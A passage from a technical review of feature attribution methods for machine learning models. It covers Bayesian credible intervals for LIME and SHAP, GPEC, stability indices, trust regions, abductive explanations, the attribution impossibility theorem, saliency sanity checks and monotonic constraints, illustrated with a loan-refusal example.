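Bayesian inference also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before any data arrive. Slack and colleagues use $\phi \mid \tau^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and a prior for $\tau^2$ so weak that it has almost no influence. After $n$ queries, let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the binary strings, $y$ the vector of outputs, and $\Pi$ the diagonal matrix of weights. Then compute

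$$V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top \Pi\, y, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[(y - Z\hat\phi)^\top \Pi\,(y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\Bigr]$$

The posterior, which is the distribution after the data arrive, has its centre at $\hat\phi$. The quantity $\hat\tau^2$ is essentially the weighted mean squared error of the linear fit, and $V$ shrinks as queries accumulate. If the error variance were known, $\phi$ would follow a normal distribution with covariance $\tau^2 V$. Averaging over the uncertainty about $\tau^2$ gives each attribution a Student's t distribution instead, which is almost normal after a few hundred queries. The 95% credible interval for feature $i$ is then roughly

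$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\tau^2\, V_{ii}}$$

Under the model's assumptions, this range has a 95% chance of containing the attribution that unlimited queries would produce. With the same queries and weights, $\hat\phi$ equals the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP attribution, so adding the interval does not change the explanation.

The error term has its own posterior, centred on zero with a variance of about $\hat\tau^2$. Slack and colleagues score the explanation's quality by the height of this distribution at zero. A tall, narrow peak means the linear explanation closely reproduces the model's outputs on nearby copies of the input.

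The 95% intervals computed from 100 queries should contain the attribution computed from 10,000 queries 95% of the time. On the test cases from a dataset of German loan applications, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 96.9% of the time and BayesSHAP's 89.6%. Across all 13 datasets and image classes, the rate ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. So BayesLIME's intervals are about right, while BayesSHAP's are somewhat too narrow on tabular data.

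### How many queries are enough?

The same mathematics gives the number of queries needed for a chosen precision. If each copy keeps each feature with probability one half, then $V_{ii}$ is about $4/(\bar\pi n)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Start with $m$ seed queries, estimate $\hat\tau^2$ from them, and solve for the number still to make:

$$G = \frac{4\,\hat\tau^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl(W/1.96\bigr)^2} - m$$

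With 200 seed queries, a squared error of 0.2, an average weight of 0.5 and $W = 0.1$, the formula gives about 415 additional queries. Halving $W$ to 0.05 quadruples the total, including the seed queries, and raises the number of additional queries to about 2,259.

Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in their appendix they set $W/1.96$ equal to the attribution's standard deviation, which makes $W$ half the width. An analyst who wants an interval 0.1 wide therefore has to set $W$ to 0.05 and make the 2,259 extra queries.

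In the two-feature loan example, utilisation contributed 10 percentage points and delinquencies 19. Errors of plus or minus 10 points would leave a lender unsure which was the principal reason, while errors of plus or minus 5 probably would not. The number of queries required also varies a lot between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision that Slack and colleagues tried, and up to 20,000 at tighter ones. A fixed default number of queries will therefore give some applicants much less precise explanations than others.

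Focused sampling is meant to save queries. The software draws a batch of candidate copies, calculates the uncertainty in the current explanation's prediction of the model's output for each, and mostly queries the model on the copies where that uncertainty is greatest. On photographs, it took about 300 queries to come close to a reference explanation built from 10,000, while random sampling took more than 450.

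Slack and colleagues also report that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. They measured stability by the largest change in the explanation relative to the size of a small change in the input. The gain presumably comes from the focused sampling they used in this comparison rather than from the Bayesian model, because the Bayesian and ordinary attributions are the same when both use the same queries. BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on the German credit data, the closest of their datasets to a lender's problem.

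Slack and colleagues ran a user study with 31 students and researchers who had a background in computer science. For 15 images of digits, they hid the parts that an explanation ranked as most important and asked participants to name the digit. They considered an explanation better if it led to more mistakes. Participants were wrong 25.7% of the time with LIME and 30.7% with BayesLIME, a difference they report as significant (p = 0.028, one-tailed). The standard errors they give, 0.003 for each figure, would imply a far smaller p-value, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. The task also measures which parts of a digit people need to recognize it, and the model may have used different parts. Participants saw only the masked images, so the study can't show whether people use credible intervals well.

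### Why a narrow interval can accompany a bad explanation

Suppose a bank's fraud model outputs 1 when exactly one of two documents shows a new address, and 0 otherwise, so changing either one alone always flips the output. If we fit a linear model with a constant term to altered copies of the input, giving every copy the same weight, both documents get an attribution of zero, because the output averages 0.5 whether or not a given document shows a new address. After 10,000 queries, the 95% interval for each attribution is about 0 ± 0.02, so the explanation is very precise even though it gives no credit to the two features that completely determine the output.

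The variance of the error term stays at 0.25 however many queries the analyst makes, so the linear explanation typically misses the output by 0.5. Slack and colleagues prove more generally that, as queries accumulate, the uncertainty about the attributions goes to zero while the variance of the error term converges to the squared error of the best linear fit. A narrow interval therefore means only that the software has found the best linear fit accurately.

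In BayesSHAP, a large error term mainly indicates strong interactions between features. Shapley values by design divide the effect of each interaction among the features involved, so they can be exactly right even when their sums predict the model's outputs on partial inputs badly.

The intervals also don't account for the analyst's choices. In the loan example, changing the baseline from a typical applicant to a borderline one reversed the principal reason, even though both sets of attributions were exact and so would have had intervals of zero width.

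Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, account for a source of uncertainty that the sampling intervals leave out. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output equals the cut-off. If the boundary twists a lot, two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake can receive the same diagnosis but have explanations that rank different features as most important, so one patient's explanation is a poor guide to the other's.

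Their method, GPEC, uses a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from some known values and attaches more uncertainty where those values are less informative. Here the known values are explanations that the analyst has already computed for a set of cases. The similarity between two cases depends on distances along the decision boundary near them. For two points $m$ and $m'$ on the boundary, the similarity is $\exp(-\lambda\, d(m, m'))$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest route along the boundary and $\lambda$ is a setting. GPEC averages this over many boundary points, with more weight on those near the two cases. A twisted boundary makes the routes longer and the similarity lower. For a new case $x$, the uncertainty is

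$$U(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top\,(K + R)^{-1}\,k_x$$

where $k(x,x)$ is the similarity of the case to itself, $k_x$ contains its similarities to the known cases, $K$ their similarities to each other, and $R$ the sampling variance of their explanations. GPEC can take $R$ from BayesLIME or BayesSHAP, so it combines sampling error with an estimate of how much explanations vary between neighbouring inputs.

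Hill and colleagues tested GPEC by simplifying models step by step. On the German credit data, the average GPEC uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 1.75 and then to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's stayed at about 0.019. On one set of colour photographs, GPEC uncertainty hardly changed. The credit result confirms that the measure responds to the complexity of the decision boundary, as they designed it to do. A more informative test would check whether explanations with high GPEC uncertainty are more often unfaithful.

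The attributions themselves don't appear in the formula. For an explainer without sampling noise, $R$ is zero, and with fixed settings the uncertainty depends only on where the cases lie relative to the boundary. Exactly computed SHAP and a nonsensical but deterministic rule would therefore receive the same score. GPEC is better understood as a warning that the model is complicated near this applicant than as an error estimate for a particular explanation.

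### Stability indices

Another approach is to perturb something, recompute the explanation and measure how far it moves. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, do this for small changes to the input. Their index, CIES (Credibility Index via Explanation Stability), adds random noise to each numerical feature, with a standard deviation of 3% of the feature's value, to imitate rounding and reporting delays. For an input $x$ and $K$ noisy copies $x_k$,

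$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,\lvert\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_k)\rvert}{\sum_j w_j\,\lvert\phi_j(x)\rvert}\right)$$

The weight $w_j$ is proportional to $1/r_j$, where $r_j$ is the feature's rank in the original explanation, so changes in the top reasons count most.

The refused applicant from the earlier example has attributions of 19 points for delinquencies and 10 for utilisation. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the denominator is 16. If a noisy copy has a utilisation of 82.4% instead of 80%, the attributions become 19.24 and 10.48. The weighted change is 0.32, and CIES is 1 − 0.32/16 = 0.98. Part of this small change is legitimate, because the model's estimate also rises, from 34% to 34.72%.

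Văduva and colleagues computed the index for 100 test cases from each of three business datasets, using 20 noisy copies per case and four kinds of model built from decision trees. They also retrained each model after adding synthetic examples of the less common outcome, a common remedy when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The table gives the average scores with exact SHAP values for the credit data and for data on employees leaving a company.

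| Model | German credit | Employee data | Employee data, synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.867 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

LightGBM's accuracy on the employee data rose slightly with the synthetic examples, from 86.4% to 87.4%, while its explanations became much less stable. So a team that checks only accuracy after retraining could miss the change. The average also hides individual cases, whose scores in that configuration ranged from 0 to 0.89. (The conclusion of the study puts random forests at 0.87 or above in every configuration, which contradicts the 0.772 in its own results.)

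The index partly measures the model instead of the explainer. For random forests, the scores correlated at 0.72 with the stability of the model's predictions, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for the other models. Văduva and colleagues reply that a manager who receives an unstable explanation doesn't care whether the model or the explainer caused it. That is fair for a warning system, but the remedy depends on the cause. LIME makes the causes harder to separate, because its random copies add sampling error unless the software reuses the same draws. LIME's scores on the credit data were lower, between 0.636 and 0.791.

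A high CIES score doesn't guarantee that the principal reason stays the same either. If two features have attributions of 10.1 and 10.0 and noise swaps them, CIES is 0.99, but a notice that lists only one reason now gives a different one. A lender would do better to count how often the listed reasons change.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of change. Its Explanation Reliability Index is $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after some ordinary, non-adversarial change. The index has separate versions for input noise, redundant features, different versions of the model, a shift in the data, and the passage of time. This is useful because an explanation can be stable under one kind of change and unstable under another. The version for model changes can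 compare retrained models, but the paper's experiments compared checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training.

The index was tested with ten random seeds and 500 random samples on brain recordings, movement data from phones, Norwegian electricity demand, and small photographs. On the electricity data, the distance between checkpoints was 0.93 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for SHAP, giving scores of 0.52 and 0.64. Under input noise, both scored about 0.5.

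These numbers don't support a ranking of explanation methods. On the brain recordings, random attributions scored as more stable over time (a distance of 0.004) than SHAP (0.012) or Integrated Gradients (0.024). One of SHAP's distances on the movement data is −0.29, but distances can't be negative. A method called MCIR has a distance of zero everywhere, but Sengupta and colleagues note that the way the method is constructed guarantees this.

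Sengupta and colleagues also include a constant explainer, which gives every input the same attributions and scores a perfect 1. A simple model built on its top-ranked features had no predictive power. The gradient-based method in the same test scored only 0.21 for stability over time, yet its top features accounted for 87% of the variance in the outcome. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. However, the least stable explainer in their comparison was the most useful, which casts doubt on whether reliability is even necessary.

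### Trust regions

Instead of measuring how much explanations change, a lender might ask how far a single explanation can be reused. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around an input in which one fixed explanation keeps meeting a quality standard. The box extends the same distance $w$, its half-width, in each direction along every feature. For an explanation $e_x$ that predicts the model's output, the quality at a nearby input $x'$ is

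$$q(x') = 1 - \lvert f(x') - e_x(x')\rvert$$

and the aim is to find the largest $w$ for which $q(x') \ge \theta$ everywhere in the box. The search needs only query access to the model and works as follows:

1. Choose a first box, a query budget $Q$ per box, and the number of boxes $Z$ to try.
2. Query the model at up to $Q$ points in the box, skipping the part inside any box that has already passed. Look for a point with quality below $\theta$.
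3. If there is no such point, the box passes. Try one twice as wide, or halfway to the current upper limit.
4. If there is one, the box fails. Try a width halfway between this box and the last one that passed.
5. After $Z$ boxes, return the largest that passed.

The method uses at most $QZ$ queries in total, or 10,000 for ten boxes at 1,000 queries each. The simplest way to choose the points in step 2 is uniformly at random. An adaptive version samples around random centres, keeps the half that produced the lowest quality, and repeats, so that it uses more queries where a failure looks likely.

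Let $q^*$ be the true lowest quality in the box and $\hat q$ the lowest that the search found. For uniform sampling in one tested region, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat q - q^* \le \epsilon) \ \ge\ 1 - \exp\bigl(-Q\,F(q^* + \epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance and $F(v)$ is the share of the region with quality $v$ or lower. If points within the tolerance of the worst make up 1% of the region, 1,000 queries miss them all with a probability below 0.00005. If they make up one part in 100,000, the same search misses them about 99% of the time.

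Nobody knows $F$, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the qualities they have sampled and replace the unknown $q^*$ with either $\hat q$ or $\theta$. But if the search has missed a small pocket of bad points, the estimate will miss it too, because it has no sample from there. The theorem is sound, but the probability a user would see is an estimate. In a synthetic test with ten features and a correct half-width of 0.10, the adaptive search with 1,000 queries per box returned an average half-width of 0.11 over ten runs, so at least one run must have accepted a box that was too large.

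The quality standard matters as much as the probability. The main experiments use $\theta = 0.75$, which allows the explanation to differ from the model's output by up to 0.25. If a bank refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 15%, an explanation could meet this standard while predicting 9% for the applicant whose estimate is 34%. A lender would need a much higher $\theta$, which would make the box smaller.

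Trust regions can save computation. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused each LIME explanation for the other applicants in its trust region. They covered the dataset with less than 20% of the queries that separate explanations would have needed.

A stronger guarantee is possible for someone who knows a limit $L$ on how fast the model's output can change. If a linear explanation with coefficients $\alpha$ matches the model exactly at $x$, its error is at most $\delta$ for every input within a distance of

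$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + L}$$

This holds with certainty and requires no queries. But a user with only query access can't establish $L$, and a model whose output jumps, such as an ensemble of decision trees, has no such limit.

### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values fix the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set $R$ is sufficient for the prediction at $x$ if

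$$\text{for every input } x':\quad x'_R = x_R \ \Rightarrow\ \text{prediction}(x') = \text{prediction}(x)$$

and it is abductive if no feature can be dropped from $R$ without breaking this condition. The sufficiency metric from the previous section is weaker, because it tests only one replacement for the missing features. Here the condition has to hold for all of them.

Suppose a model refuses an application when

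$$2A + B + C - 2.5 > 0$$

where each feature is 0 or 1, and the applicant has a 1 for all three. The score is 1.5, so the model refuses. To test a set, keep its features at 1 and give the others the values that lower the score most, which here means 0.

| Features kept at 1 | Lowest possible score | Is refusal certain? |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | −0.5 | No |
| {B} | −1.5 | No |
| {C} | −1.5 | No |
| {B, C} | −0.5 | No |
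| {A, B} | 0.5 | Yes |
| {A, C} | 0.5 | Yes |

Both {A, B} and {A, C} guarantee the refusal, and neither would if a feature were removed, so both are correct explanations. Software usually finds one by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. If it tries B before C, it ends with {A, C}, and if it tries C before B, it ends with {A, B}. A lender could therefore choose whether B or C appears in the explanation by setting the order of the checks, and either explanation would come with a proof. Listing every minimal set would remove this freedom, but a model with many features can have a very large number of such sets.

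The phrase "whatever values the other features take" also covers combinations that never occur. Suppose no real applicant has A = 1 and C = 0. If the proof excludes that combination, the lowest score with A fixed at 1 is 2 + 0 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so {A} alone guarantees the refusal. This shorter explanation is valid only if no applicant can have A = 1 and C = 0.

Proofs of this kind don't have the sampling error of LIME or the unknown $F$ of a trust region, but they need access to the inside of the model. The worst case is obvious for a weighted sum, but for a large ensemble or a neural network, software has to reason about every possible input. Dhurandhar and colleagues say formal methods are typically restricted to tree-based models and to neural networks that store their numbers at reduced precision. If a model has continuous features, an auditor who can only query it can sometimes disprove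 such an explanation by finding a counterexample, but can't prove it.

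## What can a feature attribution fail to reveal?

People who see a positive attribution often conclude that raising the feature would raise the model's output. This can be wrong even when the attribution is exact. Take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2$, and explain its output at $x = 0.3$ against a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is 0.09, and the average output over the baseline is 1/3. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so with a single feature there is only one possible answer:

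$$\phi = f(0.3) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0.09 - 0.333 \approx -0.24$$

At $x = 0.3$, the output rises with $x$ at a slope of 0.6, although the negative attribution suggests that raising $x$ would lower it. SHAP and every other complete method give the same attribution, −0.24. This value correctly measures how far the output lies from the average, rather than how it changes with $x$.

### The impossibility theorem

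In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim prove that the same failure affects models as rich as neural networks. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME or the plain gradient. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives each feature $j$ the same attribution as it would if the model were $f_j$ alone.

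Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. She has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises over that range and that it falls. She sees only the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$, where $h$ can be any rule she likes. Her specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that she keeps it. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that she rejects the first. The theorem states that

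$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin while ignoring the model scores 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The first assumption is that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

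The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution. Suppose two banks estimate risk from credit utilisation alone, and both explain their estimates by comparing the applicant with one whose utilisation is 30%.

| Utilisation | 30% (baseline) | 60% | 70% | 80% (applicant) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at bank A | 10% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Risk at bank B | 10% | 24% | 22% | 20% | 18% |

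Utilisation gets +10 points at both banks, but using slightly less credit lowers the applicant's risk at bank A and raises it at bank B. If both models gave the baseline applicant a risk of 30%, the attribution would be −10 at both banks, without any change to either model's predictions between 70% and 90% utilisation. Changing a model further away from the applicant can produce any attribution, whatever the model does nearby. Linearity extends the construction to models with more features.

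Any rule must treat the two banks alike because it receives the same $\phi$ for both. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$, so their sum is at most 1.

The theorem applies to recourse, which means finding changes that would get a person a better decision. Bank B's applicant would do worse after paying the cards down from 80% to 70%, but the attribution doesn't show this. The theorem also applies to spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. That conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values, though it may still be true.

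However, the theorem describes the worst case over a very broad class of models, and users often know that their model belongs to a narrower class. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the bank has constrained its model so that risk never falls as utilisation rises, the model cannot behave like bank B's. It can also help to ask only whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The gradient shows this without error, because a derivative measures that sensitivity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail on this question, since they also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input.

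A rich class isn't always necessary for failure, though. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain them at $x = 1$. They show that for some baselines the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. (Their proof needs the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.)

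### Results on trained networks

Ordinary training might avoid the awkward models in the proof. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They explained 20 test examples per network. To find the true answer for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example, varied the feature across them in even steps up to 10% of its full range in each direction, and recorded the network's outputs.

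For recourse, the question was whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for turning attributions into answers and plotted the resulting true and false positive rates.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some tasks and no better on others. On images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. The image result is less relevant to how people use explanations, because the experiments treated each pixel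 as a separate feature and few people ask what one pixel does.

Part of SHAP's poor result on recourse may come from the rule used to read it, which predicts that raising a feature will raise the output whenever the attribution exceeds the threshold. Suppose risk falls steadily as income rises. An applicant with a below-average income gets a positive attribution for income, because the low income adds to the risk. Even for this very simple model, the rule wrongly predicts that a higher income would increase the risk. A loan officer who notices that the income is below the baseline would correctly predict the opposite. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was every feature's minimum, since no value can then lie below the baseline. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule.

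### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model for the answer. This can take as little as one query, as when the applicant in the earlier example wants to know whether paying the cards down to 30% would be enough. The query returns 19%, so the applicant would be refused again.

Open-ended questions cost more. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to any combination of small changes in $p$ features, such as the pixels of a watermark. She tries $n$ random combinations, changing each feature by up to $\delta$, and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them raises the output. A model that ignores the features never sets off this test, so its specificity is 1. If the output can't change faster than a known limit $L$, and the response she is looking for reaches at least $\varepsilon$, the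 paper gives the sensitivity as

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

For ten features, $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% and a response of 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues report a sensitivity of over 90% with roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the region where the model responds lies wholly inside the range being tested. If a model responds only when all ten changes are above 4%, its region is $2^{10}$ times smaller than the formula assumes, and 20,000 random queries would find it about 0.2% of the time. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature is certain to find the response in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ queries, because every possible combination lies within 0.84 percentage points of a tested one in each feature. With 20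 features, the grid would need 3.5 billion queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries avoids this exponential growth for such a broad class of models.

The auditor also has to know $L$, which she can't establish from queries alone, as with trust regions. In practice she would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether adding a particular watermark changes the diagnosis, which takes two queries per image. *RoentMod* (2025) follows this approach for chest X-rays. It uses a generative model to alter the images so that researchers can test whether a diagnostic model relies on a shortcut.

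### Sanity checks and planted shortcuts

Researchers had found failures of attribution by experiment several years before the theorem. Most of this work concerns saliency maps, which show an image's attributions by highlighting pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any method should pass. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

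Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to locate important regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still showed the bird's outline and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the ranking by signed attribution lost all correlation with the original. People who judged the map by eye could easily have missed the change.

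*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and the label depended on only one of them. A method can therefore fail the original test partly because each image contains only one object worth highlighting, and passing is also weak evidence that a method is reliable.

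A sanity check can rule out an explanation method that ignores the model, but auditors usually want to find faults that nobody has told them about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known faults by adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

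When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's attributions highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted couldn't safely conclude that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

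An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions don't expose the fault in this case. Their figures support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and normal models were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays), so the fault did change the maps. But an auditor with only the faulty model can't make this comparison. In a study with 200 participants, those who didn't know about possible faults gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

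In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but the error was caused by the missing patch, which no map of the test image could highlight. Possible remedies include combining many maps instead of inspecting them one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises attributions by image segment and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares sets of three models and applies a statistical test to the whole dataset.

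Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Feature salience*, that the comparison between models matters. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first network clearly used the watermark. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped distinguish the two animals.

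The five attribution methods gave nearly the same results whether the network had learned from an informative or an uninformative watermark. For every network, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of an image. For some methods, the effect reversed when the researchers encoded the same pictures with dark pixels as high numbers.

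This casts doubt on a well-known success story, in which a saliency map revealed that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have done so, but the map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if it hadn't. However, the researchers discarded the signs of the attributions, the part of Integrated Gradients' output that the 2018 tests found to be sensitive to the model. A network that ignores the watermark as a clue may also still process it to see the animal underneath, so highlighting it isn't necessarily unfaithful. Even so, the highlighting doesn't help an auditor find shortcuts, whereas the fall in AUROC, which comes from testing the network directly, does.

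Researchers have since applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a common automatic score for these labels was similar for trained models and models with random weights.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

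The experiments so far assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be informative. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context, such as when a developer debugs a model. It calls a loan refusal an adversarial context. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest.

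One paper argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so a bank can choose among many defensible explanations of a decision. The choice of method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself all affect the result. On the German credit data, the paper reports more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, each stating a change that would have reversed the decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. A bank can benefit from this freedom without doing anything dishonest, although a provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

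*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to a single model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. A faithful ranking without ties can flip up to half the time when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. Combining many models makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied, and the ranking no longer describes the one model that made the decision.

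Bordt and colleagues point out that an outside examiner must be able to query the model to check even whether an explanation has anything to do with it. With that access, she can test the model directly for whatever concerns her, such as discrimination, using data and tests of her own choosing, so she doesn't need the bank's explanations. Access to the source code would let her check that the bank computed the explanations properly, but not that it chose the right kind.

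An explanation can be true or false once it is clear what it means, which weakens the claim that there is no true reason. A regulator could specify both the meaning and the reference profile. Bordt and colleagues object that no choice is uniquely reasonable, but a rule can bind every lender equally even if other rules would also be reasonable. Lenders would still be free to choose their models.

Their argument about examiners is stronger, but it doesn't extend to applicants, who can't query the model. A refused applicant who reads "age of automobile" in the notice can check whether the bank has the right car on file. An examiner testing the model for discrimination would be unlikely to notice that the bank had the wrong car.

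## What can be guaranteed by constraining the model, or by choosing a simpler one?

A bank can build its model so that higher credit utilisation never lowers the estimated risk for any applicant. Nobody then has to infer the direction of that effect from an attribution. A constraint like this guarantees only the stated property, and the rest of the model stays as opaque as before. The bank could also use a model simple enough for the loan officer to read in full. This doesn't guarantee any particular property, but it lets people check the model for many.

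### Monotonicity

A model $f$ is non-decreasing in feature $i$ if, for all values of the other features,

$$x_i \le x_i' \ \Rightarrow\ f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_d) \le f(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_d)$$

and non-increasing if the second inequality points the other way. A bank would typically require its risk estimate to be non-decreasing in utilisation and delinquencies, and non-increasing in income and length of credit history. The two-feature loan formula from earlier already meets this standard, because both features only ever add to the risk.

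The inequality isn't strict, so the model guarantees that using less credit can't hurt the applicant, but it may not help her either. The guarantee also applies only to two files that differ in a single feature. Someone who pays off her oldest card and closes it may also shorten the credit history on her file, and her estimated risk can then rise without violating the inequality.

Monotonicity is also hard to confirm by looking at plots. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of default for a person with one missed card payment and one missed loan payment, 18% for the same person with only one of the two, and 25% with neither. Plots that change one feature at a time, starting from this person's file, look sensible, but a clean record would raise the estimated risk. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, found a real case of this kind in a network trained on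 COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from 6,172 people arrested in Florida. This happened although they had penalised the network during training for violating monotonicity.

### How software enforces it

Many credit models are ensembles of boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than two delinquencies, and assigns a number to each final group, or leaf. The software trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their numbers. If every tree is non-decreasing in delinquencies, the sum is too, so the software only has to constrain one tree at a time.

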